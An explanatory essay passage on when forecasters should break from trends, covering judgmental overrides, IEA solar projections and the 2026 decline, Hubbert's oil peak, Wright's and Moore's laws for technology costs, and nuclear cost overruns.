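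Meehl meant the broken leg as an exception. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 comparisons between formulas and the informal judgment of clinicians, and the formula did at least as well in every one. But people see such exceptions too often. The food manufacturer's staff found a reason to change more than 90 percent of their forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin blame how easily people explain random movements. They repeat the writer Nassim Taleb's story about the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported. The Bloomberg news channel used the capture to explain a rise in the price of US government bonds and, half an hour later, to explain a fall.

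Even a forecaster who is good at spotting exceptions will raise many false alarms if exceptions are rare. Suppose 5 percent of forecasts need an override, and the forecaster flags 90 percent of those but also 20 percent of the rest. Only about 19 percent of the flagged forecasts will actually need an override.

Automated systems that adjust forecasts can make the same mistakes. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes one that compares current conditions with similar earlier periods to adjust a base forecast. In tests on data from PJM, which runs a large US electricity grid, the system sometimes changed forecasts that were already nearly correct, and sometimes moved forecasts in the wrong direction. It was more likely to move them in the wrong direction when conditions were only slightly unusual and the earlier periods gave conflicting evidence.

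Sometimes people do have information that justifies an override. In the experiments in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could override a language model's recommended stock orders improved on its decisions. In one case, some orders had been lost and would never arrive. The model did not always detect the loss, and people ordered more to make up for the missing stock. A lost order resembles Meehl's broken leg because its effect is plain once someone has spotted it.

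### When known causes oppose the trend

A more limited way to use knowledge of causes is to stop extending a trend when known causes push against it. Armstrong and Collopy (1993) tested this rule in *Causal Forces*. The forecaster predicts that the series will stay at its latest value and does not try to guess how far it will turn. Managers, for example, push back against a move in inventories in either direction, because large stocks cost money to hold and small ones mean poor service.

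In 20 of the yearly series that Armstrong and Collopy examined, the recent trend ran opposite to the direction expected from the causes. For these series, a flat forecast had a median error of 6.8 percent one year ahead, compared with 8.3 percent for a standard method that extends the trend. Six years ahead, the errors were 11.9 and 19.9 percent. On their other error measure, which compares the two methods on each series, the flat forecast did better at one year, but the trend method did about 10 percent better at six. Twenty series are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

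They then applied the rule to contrary trends in four more data sets: US Navy personnel, Chinese epidemics, product sales, and a mix of economic and demographic series. The flat forecast had about 17 percent less error at short range and 43 percent less at long range. The authors treated every trend in the Navy data as contrary, so those data don't test whether anyone can pick out contrary trends. Two of the other sets are a better test, and the rule cut long-range errors by 36 percent for product sales and 55 percent for the economic and demographic series.

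Only about a fifth of the trends in the economic data were contrary, so using the rule across all the data would cut average error by less than 4 percent for short-range forecasts and almost 9 percent for long-range ones. Where the causes agreed with the trend, extending it gave about half the error of a flat forecast. A forecaster who is too quick to predict that trends will stop can therefore add more error than the rule removes.

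The direction of the causes can also indicate which way a forecast is likely to miss. Collopy, in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, examined 671 forecasts that extended trends running against the causes and found that 81 percent of the errors fell on the side to which the causes pointed. A forecaster who keeps such a trend should at least widen the forecast range on that side.

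The rule can only weaken a trend. If a series is growing and the causes favour growth, it leaves the trend unchanged, so it doesn't support a forecast that growth will speed up.

### From monthly sales to one-off technology forecasts

The tendency to see too many exceptions probably carries over to technology forecasts, where there is less feedback to correct it. Someone who predicts a break in a ten-year technology trend may get one result in a decade. Sales forecasters had unusually good conditions for unlearning the tendency, with thousands of similar cases and results within weeks, yet more than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction. None of the companies reviewed why such mistakes happened, and their software made past errors hard to see.

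The optimism probably carries over too, but as a bias toward whatever outcome the forecaster wants. Sales staff want high sales, so they tend to forecast too high. An investor in a new technology and a company it threatens would tend to err in opposite directions.

In long-range technology forecasts, large changes are a much less reliable sign of good information. That link seems to depend on forecasters having to answer for mistakes soon, and someone who predicts a dramatic break 15 years from now may never have to. Technology forecasters also can't assume that halving upward changes will work for them, because it worked for the company forecasters studied only because they overshot by a factor of about two. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, an algorithm that learned how much weight to give human judgment was more accurate than plain overriding, but it too needs past judgments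 to learn from.

Most promotions lift sales for a few weeks, whereas a trend break lasts. Companies have also run enough promotions to know their average effect, although Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal found in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* that other information could distract forecasters even from that average. A new technique may have no comparable predecessors to average. The overrides also concerned only the next week or month, but a mistake about a growth rate compounds for years.

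Armstrong and Collopy's rule comes closer to the technology forecaster's problem, because they tested it on yearly data up to six years ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that their wider set of rules, which includes causal forces, works best when the forecaster knows the field well, the trend is strong and the forecast date is distant. But the forecaster has to know which way the causes push. In the 25 series where the coders disagreed or were unsure, using their best guess made the forecasts slightly worse than ignoring the causes.

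## Solar power and oil: breaks called too early, missed or called in time

Solar forecasters have called a break too early and underestimated one when it came. For most of two decades, the world's best-known energy outlook projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. In 2026 they fell by much more than the leading forecasters had expected a year earlier.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based body that advises governments, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* each year. The report projects the energy system decades ahead under several sets of policy assumptions. The solar figures discussed here are for capacity installed each year, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt of panels in full sun produces about as much power as a large nuclear reactor.

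### A plateau that moved up every year

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, charted the agency's successive projections since the early 2000s against actual worldwide installations. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how each projection in the main scenario starts at the latest actual figure and then runs roughly flat. A year later the actual figure is higher, so the next projection starts higher and runs flat again.

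Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 in a peer-reviewed study. They report in a pv magazine summary that the projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but far too low for solar. So the agency was not bad at forecasting in general. The LUT group is hardly neutral, since it publishes much higher solar scenarios of its own, but anyone can check the capacity figures.

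| Edition of the Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW of solar in total by 2030 | The world passed this in 2016 |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | The world passed this around the start of 2015 |
| 2018 | Roughly 100 GW a year for two decades | 634 to 664 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly installations peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 634 to 664 GW in 2025 |

The last row comes from the most ambitious scenario in that edition, a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. The world had roughly reached the scenario's peak rate 15 years early.

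A plain trend line would have done far better than the flat line, which was too low for 2025 by a factor of more than six. The world installed 6 or 7 GW in 2008 and about 100 GW in 2018. Continuing that decade's growth rate for another seven years gives 640 to 720 GW in 2025, and the actual figure was 634, 655 or 664 GW, depending on who counted. The match is partly luck, because growth was very uneven. The trade association SolarPower Europe puts growth at 85 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

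To explain why the projections kept going flat, Koomey compared scenarios within the same edition. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies that would otherwise expire was enough to almost double yearly installations by 2040. He concludes that the agency treated policy as the main and perhaps the only cause of growth. That leaves out the cost of solar panels, which has fallen by 20 to 25 percent with every doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of panels at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for another twenty years would multiply that by five and, at the historical rate, make panels 40 to 50 percent cheaper, but yearly installations in the scenario don't rise in response.

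Koomey also asks why, if policy caused the past growth, the same policy would not keep causing it. The answer depends on whether the policy fixes a quantity or a price. Installations stay flat if a government pays for a fixed quantity each year, whereas if it guarantees a price to anyone who builds, as China did until 2025, they rise every time panels become cheaper.

He suspects that the agency's model also capped the share of electricity that wind and solar could supply, to reflect the difficulty of running a grid on them. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had found that similar caps in a US government model held back wind power even under high carbon taxes. If he is right, the agency had identified a real obstacle but expected it to limit growth much too early.

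### Are the scenarios forecasts?

The IEA's standing reply to this criticism is that the Outlook's scenarios show where a stated set of policies would lead and are not forecasts, since governments keep adopting new policies. This is a fair point, but it makes the scenarios almost impossible to test, because some government has always changed a policy by the time the outcome is known.

But the agency also publishes a shorter-range report on renewables that it does call a forecast. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, compared three editions. In 2020 the agency expected the world to add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds between 2022 and 2026. A year later it expected 1,496 GW, and in 2022 about 1,920 GW.

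The IEA attributed the 2022 revision to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to governments' policy responses. Neither can explain the 2021 revision, which came before the invasion and was nearly as large (404 GW, compared with 424 GW in 2022).

Even the last of the three forecasts was too low. SolarPower Europe's figures imply that solar alone added about 1,290 GW from 2022 to 2024, more than the 2020 forecast for all renewables over five years. By the end of 2025, solar additions since the start of 2022 had reached about 1,955 GW. Different bodies count capacity differently, but that total doesn't include wind or hydropower. So the agency's figures were also too low when it meant them as forecasts, and its reply excuses only part of the record.

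In 2025 the revisions changed direction. The IEA's *Renewable electricity*, a chapter of that year's renewables report, lowered expected growth in capacity to 2030 by 5 percent, or 248 GW. Solar made up over 70 percent of the cut. The agency almost halved its growth forecast for the United States, where tax credits were ending early. It cut China's by 5 percent because it expected a change in how the government pays for new solar plants to reduce investors' profits somewhat.

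### The fall of 2026

That reform turned out to matter much more. The IEA now expects the world to install 547 GW of solar power in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The research company BloombergNEF (BNEF) expects 556 GW, down from about 655 GW. Both blame China. BNEF expects Chinese installations to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW and those in the rest of the world to rise from 272 GW to 313 GW.

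Before June 2025, new solar plants in China got 15- to 20-year contracts at prices tied to the local price of coal power. Since then, developers have had to bid in provincial auctions and sell on wholesale markets. Patel (2026), in *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*, explains that the auctions guarantee a price for only a certain amount of capacity, so far at much lower levels than before. Other projects have to find their own buyers.

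The government had announced the change in February 2025, and developers hurried to finish projects under the old rules. Monthly installations rose from 45 GW in April to 93 GW in May, then dropped to 14 GW in June. In April 2026 China installed 10 GW, 79 percent less than a year earlier. Part of that drop reflects the rush, which had inflated the April 2025 figure.

The rush doesn't explain the whole fall. If developers had only moved projects forward from 2026 to 2025, the average of the two years should lie on the old growth path. BNEF's figures average about 605 GW, barely above the LUT researchers' 593 GW for 2024. Growth has stopped, at least for now, even after allowing for the change in timing.

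The other cause is saturation. Solar plants in the same region all produce at the same hours, so each new one lowers the midday price that the others earn. When the grid can't take all the power, operators switch plants off (curtailment). pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026) reports 397 hours of negative electricity prices in Spain in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 555 in all of 2025. Low prices reduce the income of plants that sell on the open market, but not of those with a guaranteed price. China's reform therefore exposed its developers to a problem that had been growing for years.

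People who follow the Chinese market disagree about which cause matters more. In a LinkedIn post that Patel quotes, David Fishman, of the consultancy Lantau Group, called blaming falling demand a "major oversimplification". He thinks developers and banks are still working out how to finance plants without a guaranteed income. If so, installations should recover once they work that out. Saturation, by contrast, would last until there are enough power lines and storage.

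### How BloombergNEF's forecast came down

BNEF did forecast a pullback in December 2025, the first fall in its records, which go back to 2000. Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) gives BNEF's reasons as new policies in China and the United States, and curtailment and falling power prices in markets such as Spain and Brazil. The table tracks BNEF's forecast for 2026 in gigawatts. The early 2025 figures come from pv magazine and the rest from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

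| Date of the forecast | World | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 753 | | |
| December 2025 | 649 | 341 | 308 |
| August 2026 | 649 | about 311 | about 338 |
| October 2026 | 584 | 271 | 313 |
| 30 November 2026 | 556 | 243 | 313 |

If the latest estimate holds, BNEF's December forecast was almost exactly right outside China, and the whole miss came from China. The world total now looks 93 GW lower than BNEF had forecast, which is more than its stated margin of error of 10 percent, or about 65 GW.

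BNEF was right about the direction and the causes, but its forecast of 649 GW was still 17 percent above the latest estimate. That was only slightly more accurate than repeating the 2025 figure, which would have been 18 percent too high. BNEF did much better than a forecast that extended the previous year's 12 percent growth, which would have been 32 percent too high. Almost all of that advantage came from expecting growth to stop rather than from predicting a fall.

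The company was also slow to lower its world forecast. By early June, official data showed Chinese installations down 56 percent in March and 79 percent in April, yet the company's world forecast in August was the same as in December. It had cut its forecast for China by about 30 GW but raised its forecast for the rest of the world by as much. It has since reversed most of that increase.

Other forecasters did better on China than BNEF did in December 2025. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* (2025) reports that S&P Global Energy expected a drop in Chinese installations of about 24 percent that same month. Caixin Global's *China's New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026) reports that China's own industry association forecast a drop of between 24 and 43 percent in February. BNEF's latest figure, 37 percent, falls inside that range.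 The range is wide, but the 8 percent fall implied by BNEF's December figures is well outside it.

None of these outcomes is final, and the counts still differ. The consultancy Intertek CEA puts global solar for 2026 at close to 650 GW, according to *Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026* (2026).

### The first fall in how long?

Reports of the 2026 fall in solar additions differ on when the last one happened, though they conflict less than they seem to. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) cites GlobalData's view that this is the first fall since 2018. The IEA calls it the first in over a decade, and SolarPower Europe calls it the first in over 20 years.

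In mid-2018 China abruptly cut its solar subsidies, and world installations barely grew that year. When growth is that small, a different counting method can turn it into a small fall. For example, China's official figure for its 2025 installations is 315 GW, while BNEF's is 383 GW. The official figure measures the alternating current that plants can deliver to the grid, while BNEF adds up the panels' rated direct-current output, which is higher. Organizations can also differ over when a plant counts as installed.

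"The first in over a decade" is true even if the world total last fell more than two decades ago. The wording may also allow for 2012, another year when the total hardly changed. China's own total last fell in 2019, which explains some of the "first in seven years" headlines. Whichever count is right, growth only paused in 2012 and 2018, and there was nothing like a drop of 14 or 15 percent.

### A break, or the old error again?

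The IEA and BNEF both expect growth to return in 2027, but slowly. For 2030 the IEA forecasts 632 GW and BNEF 658 GW, each almost the same as its own count for 2025. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the agency's total for 2026 to 2031, which averages about 600 GW a year. On Hoekstra's chart this forecast would look like another flat line, with a dip at the start.

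A forecaster who takes the outside view, with past predictions of a solar plateau as the reference class, would discount this one heavily. Jenny Chase, BNEF's lead solar analyst, reasoned this way in June 2026. Because solar and storage had historically beaten forecasts, she expected them to outgrow BNEF's own long-range models. Five months later she and her colleagues wrote that 2026 was the year the forecasts turned out too optimistic. One bad year does not refute a view about 2050, but it shows that forecasters cannot tell from a record of errors in one direction when the direction will change.

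The 2018 episode is also a reason for caution. After China cut its subsidies, its installations fell for two years, to about 30 GW in 2019. By 2025 they were ten times as high. The industry association expects another recovery, though a much smaller one, with up to 300 GW in China by 2028 on the official count and nearly 900 GW worldwide, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*. SolarPower Europe says the latest fall is not a structural slowdown, even though its *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) lowered its forecast for total capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 terawatts (thousands of gigawatts). With about 3 terawatts in place at the start of 2026, the lower forecast still implies more than 700 GW of new capacity a year.

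On the other hand, people can now measure the obstacle to solar's growth. When the agency drew its flat lines in the 2000s and 2010s, any limit on solar's share of the grid was an assumption in a model. Solar now supplies 9 percent of the world's electricity, three times its share five years ago, and there are records of midday prices and curtailment.

The old growth rate also can't last much longer. At the pace of 2008 to 2018, yearly installations would rise from about 650 GW in 2025 to more than 4,000 GW in 2032. Since 3,000 GW supplies 9 percent of today's electricity, the panels added in 2032 alone would supply another 12 percent or more. Some slowdown was therefore certain, and the dispute was only about when it would come. The LUT researchers, who were right about the agency's bias, expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW a year in the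 2030s. Those numbers now look high, so forecasters can also overcorrect for someone else's pessimism.

The evidence that the trend has broken is much better than the evidence that installations will be flat until 2030. Growth of around 30 percent a year is very probably over. But on BNEF's figures, installations outside China grew by 15 percent in 2026. If they grow by 10 percent a year from here and China doesn't recover, the world will install about 700 GW in 2030, more than either body expects. For the total to reach only BNEF's 658 GW with China still at 243 GW, growth elsewhere would have to slow to about 7 percent a year. That could happen if other countries run into the same midday glut as Spain, but the 2030 forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

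### Hubbert's peak

Forecasters rarely call a break well in advance, and the most famous example concerns oil. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, presented a paper called *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* at an oil industry meeting in Texas. US oil output had been rising for almost a century. Hubbert reasoned that output of a finite resource starts and ends at zero, and that the area under the output curve equals the total amount of oil that will ever be extracted. An estimate of that total, combined with the record of past output, limits the peak to a fairly narrow range of dates.

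He drew his first curves by hand. His later work used the equation for a sigmoid. If $Q$ is the oil extracted so far and $U$ the total that anyone will ever extract, yearly output is

$$P = rQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{U}\right).$$

While $Q$ is small compared with $U$, the bracket is close to 1 and the amount extracted grows at the rate $r$, so the curve looks exponential. As $Q$ rises, the bracket shrinks, and output peaks when half the oil has been extracted.

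Hubbert projected when oil output in the United States outside Alaska would peak, using two estimates of total recoverable oil. With 150 billion barrels, the peak would come in about 1965, and with 200 billion, in about 1970. Output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, roughly a sixth above his curve, and had dropped to about 5 million by 2008. Someone extending the trend in 1956 would have missed both the peak and the decline.

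The success depended partly on the choice of total, since only the higher of his two figures gave the right year. In 1962 he tried to calculate the total from discovery and production records instead of using geologists' estimates. This more systematic method gave 170 billion barrels and a peak in the late 1960s, which was slightly less accurate than the forecast from his higher figure.

Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure water. US output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and averaged more than 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The states outside Alaska have now produced more than the 200 billion barrels that Hubbert took as his upper total. His equation treats the total, $U$, as fixed by geology, but $U$ also depends on technology and price. The call was right for almost 40 years and then failed because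 nobody had included the oil that this technique would make recoverable.

Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels and put the peak at about 2000, with output of 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual output in 2000 was about twice that and still rising. In 1974 he moved the peak to 1995. The geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in 1998 that output of conventional oil would start to decline before 2010, and Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's at Shell, picked Thanksgiving Day 2005. World output of all liquid fuels was around 85 million barrels a day that year and had passed 100 million by 2019. Campbell and Laherrère have a partial defence, since output of conventional crude more or less stopped growing in the mid-2000s and shale and other sources supplied most of the increase, but the public warning was about running short of oil.

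Even so, Hubbert's failed forecast of world oil output was more accurate than extending the trend. In 1956 world output was about 6 billion barrels a year and doubling every ten years. At that rate it would have passed 120 billion barrels in 2000, about five times the actual figure, while Hubbert's forecast was too low by a factor of two. He put the ceiling in the wrong place, but over 44 years that produced a smaller error than assuming no ceiling. The IEA's forecast of a solar plateau, by contrast, did far worse over the seven years from 2018 to 2025 than a plain trend line would have done.

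The ceiling on solar power could rise, as oil's did. Storage lets a grid use midday power in the evening, and BNEF expects the world to install 41 percent more battery power in 2026 than in 2025. But by Chase's calculation in June, the batteries added in 2026 could store only about 43 minutes of peak output from the new solar panels that BNEF then expected for the year.

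## Technology costs and Moore's law: fitted curves against expert judgment

The IEA's flat solar projections took little account of how fast panels were getting cheaper. Forecasters usually project such costs with one of two fitted curves. *Moore's law*, in its general form, has the cost of a technology fall by a fixed share each year. It takes its name from Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost fall by a fixed share each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles:

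$$\text{Moore: } p = p_0\,e^{\mu t} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } p = aX^{b}$$

Here $t$ is time, $X$ is cumulative output, $a$ is the cost of the first unit, and $\mu$ and $b$ are negative when costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by $2^b$, so the "learning rate" is $1 - 2^b$.

Suppose a product costs 100, its learning rate is 20 percent, and cumulative output doubles every two years. After ten years, or five doublings, Wright's law gives a cost of $100 \times 0.8^5$, or 33. Moore's law, fitted to the same history, gives a cost decline of 10.6 percent a year, which also leads to 33. But if output growth slows so that a doubling takes five years, Wright's law gives 64 after ten years, while Moore's law still gives 33.

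The history of most technologies can't settle which law is right, because the two laws make the same predictions when output grows exponentially, as it nearly always has. Solar power may soon provide a test. Its cumulative capacity doubled about every 2.7 years between 2018 and 2025, but if installations stay at 600 gigawatts a year, the next doubling will take five years. At a learning rate of 20 to 25 percent, Wright's law implies that the yearly fall in panel costs will then slow from 8–10 percent to 4–6 percent. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law if installations slow. They treat the choice between the laws as an open question.

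### Testing the curves on the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a curve only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The law used mattered about a tenth as much as the technology being forecast. One law that combined time and output fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

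Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their version of Moore's law starts from the latest cost and adds the average change plus a random shock each year. The shocks are permanent, so the model represents every surprise as a small jump in cost.

This gives a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. If the forecaster has $m$ past yearly changes and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the logarithm of cost is about

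$$\hat{K}\,\sqrt{\tau\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}}\,,$$

where $\hat{K}$ is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for shocks that pile up after the forecast, and $\tau/m$ for error in the estimated slope, which matters more at long horizons and less when the record is long. The table uses $\hat{K} = 0.15$, the value for solar panels, and shows the factor by which a typical forecast would miss.

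| Past yearly changes | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 33 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another like it. With a correction for this, the predicted errors matched those of more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. For solar panels, with 33 years of data, the correction raises the typical error in a ten-year forecast from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.1.

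Farmer and Lafond didn't model trend breaks, but their measured forecast errors include the effect of any that occurred. They conclude that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. Their test of record length supports this, because errors kept shrinking as they fitted longer histories, up to 16 years, roughly as they would have if every slope had stayed constant.

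The sample flatters the method somewhat, since Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to pick the technologies that were improving. A forecaster standing in the past could not have done that. But their own forecast for solar panels was a real one, and it has done well. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and a fall of 10 percent a year would have brought them to about 30 cents in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual figure at 26 cents. (The two figures use dollars of different years, which makes little difference here.)

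### Curves and experts on the same costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests fitted curves against expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs. For the six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and actual 2019 costs, the curves' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The curves' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

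Forecasts from both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, costs broke from their trend and fell faster, and the experts did not foresee it, although they could consider policies that a fitted curve leaves out. The comparison covers six related technologies over at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding from it that curves usually beat experts.

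Experts may also know more than they are willing to forecast. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that specialists risk being laughed at if they predict that costs will fall 80 percent in ten years, even though solar costs have done so. Experts seem to do better when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers then convert these ratings into learning rates using the records of other technologies. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

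The large computer models used to inform climate policy did much worse than either curve. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the actual rate was 15 percent. Over ten years, the average projection implied a total fall of 23 percent, while costs actually fell by 80 percent. Many of the models also contained a "floor cost" below which solar could not go, which amounts to a forecast that the trend will level off. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors.

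Way and colleagues used Wright's law without cost floors and added error ranges based on the same kind of hindcasting. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that costs have mostly stayed within the forecasts' 95 percent ranges so far. But Farmer co-wrote both papers, and the ranges are wide enough that costs can easily stay inside them. The range for solar electricity in 2050, if the world gives up fossil fuels quickly, is about 2 to 40 dollars per megawatt-hour.

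The cost of electricity from new solar plants rose from 43 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2024 to 44 in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the International Renewable Energy Agency, say that solar and onshore wind costs have begun to stabilise, and they expect slower declines up to 2035. One flat year is weak evidence of a break. If solar electricity costs are about as noisy as panel prices, a 2 percent rise when a 10 percent fall was expected is a miss of less than one standard deviation.

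Battery packs cost 117 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 111 in 2025 but still 92 percent below the 2010 price, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). If the price had fallen by about 15 percent, the yearly average since 2010, it would have been about 95 dollars. But prices rose 16 percent in North America, where tariffs increased, and fell 4 percent in Europe, so the rise probably has little to do with the technology. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou said that shifts in supply, demand and policy rarely change the trend over five to ten years, as IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026) reports. Prices fell again after the only earlier rise, in 2022, which supports her view. BloombergNEF expects another fall in 2027, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

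### When the parts move at different speeds

A technology's total cost can fall more slowly over time even if each part of that cost keeps changing at the same rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer split solar and wind costs into equipment and everything else, mainly installation. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. For wind, turbine costs have fallen by 4 percent a year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. If the two parts start out equal, the total falls by 2 percent in the first year but by only about 1 percent a year after 25 years, because the part that doesn't fall makes up a growing share. A single curve fitted to the total will miss this slowdown.

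Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the cost of wind power is heading for a floor of about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. Unlike the floors in the climate models, this one is based on a measured trend with a plausible cause. Turbines got cheaper per unit of power largely by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. But the level of the floor is doubtful, because Dardour and Zamora put the average for new onshore wind in 2025 at 33 dollars, already below it. The two averages may not be calculated in the same way, so the discrepancy casts more doubt on the number than on the slowdown.

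### Nuclear power, where costs rose

Nuclear capacity grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar did later, and a forecaster who expected the usual learning curve would have predicted cheaper reactors. Instead, the cost of electricity from new US plants generally doubled or tripled. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

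Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of US nuclear construction costs and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. Stricter safety rules explained only part of the rise. The pattern has continued. Two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

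Nuclear power's own record showed rising costs, and assuming that new plants would cost as much as the latest ones would probably have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts. The mistake was in expecting costs to fall because they had fallen for other technologies, not in extrapolation itself. Designers of fusion plants must also decide whether to assume falling costs, but they have no cost record to work from. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds Wright's law to fusion cost estimates, and names magnet modules and standardised buildings as parts that might get cheaper with repetition. Fission's record suggests that costs are more likely to fall for the modules than for the buildings.

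### The many ends of Moore's law

Moore himself was the first to correctly predict a break in the trend for chips. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by about 1980. He attributed past growth to larger chips, finer features and cleverer layouts, and he thought designers had nearly run out of ways to save space through layout. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the doubling time did lengthen to two years.

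Predictions of a complete stop have done much worse. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulation broke down or it leaked current when switched off. They concluded that a square centimetre of silicon could hold at most 10 to 100 million transistors. That was a bold forecast for its time, but Apple's M1 chip of 2020 has about 13 billion per square centimetre.

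In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that the insulating layer in transistors would soon be only a few atoms thick, so electrons would tunnel through it, and that nobody knew a solution. He was right about the material then in use, but in 2007 Intel replaced it with one based on hafnium, which insulates as well in a thicker layer. The number of transistors in Intel's desktop processors rose from 9.5 million in early 1999 to 410 million in late 2007, doubling about every 19 months.

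Later predictions that Moore's law would end relied more on cost. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip architect then at the US defence research agency DARPA, expected it to end between 2020 and 2022, when further shrinking would no longer pay for itself. The industry forecast in its 2016 roadmap that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021, but manufacturers brought out a new generation in 2022. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Moore's law was fitted to processors from 1970 to 2014. Every transistor count from the next four years fell within the forecast range.

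Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in September 2022. Nvidia's largest chip had 80 billion transistors that year and 208 billion in 2024. Doubling every two years from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 gives 218 billion in 2024. The match is partly luck, and it depends on counting Nvidia's two joined pieces of silicon as one chip. Huang was also talking about cost. He argued that silicon wafers had become much more expensive, and he had a commercial interest in saying so because Nvidia was selling graphics cards at higher prices. Moore's 1965 paper was about cost too, so Moore's original claim could fail while transistor counts keep rising.

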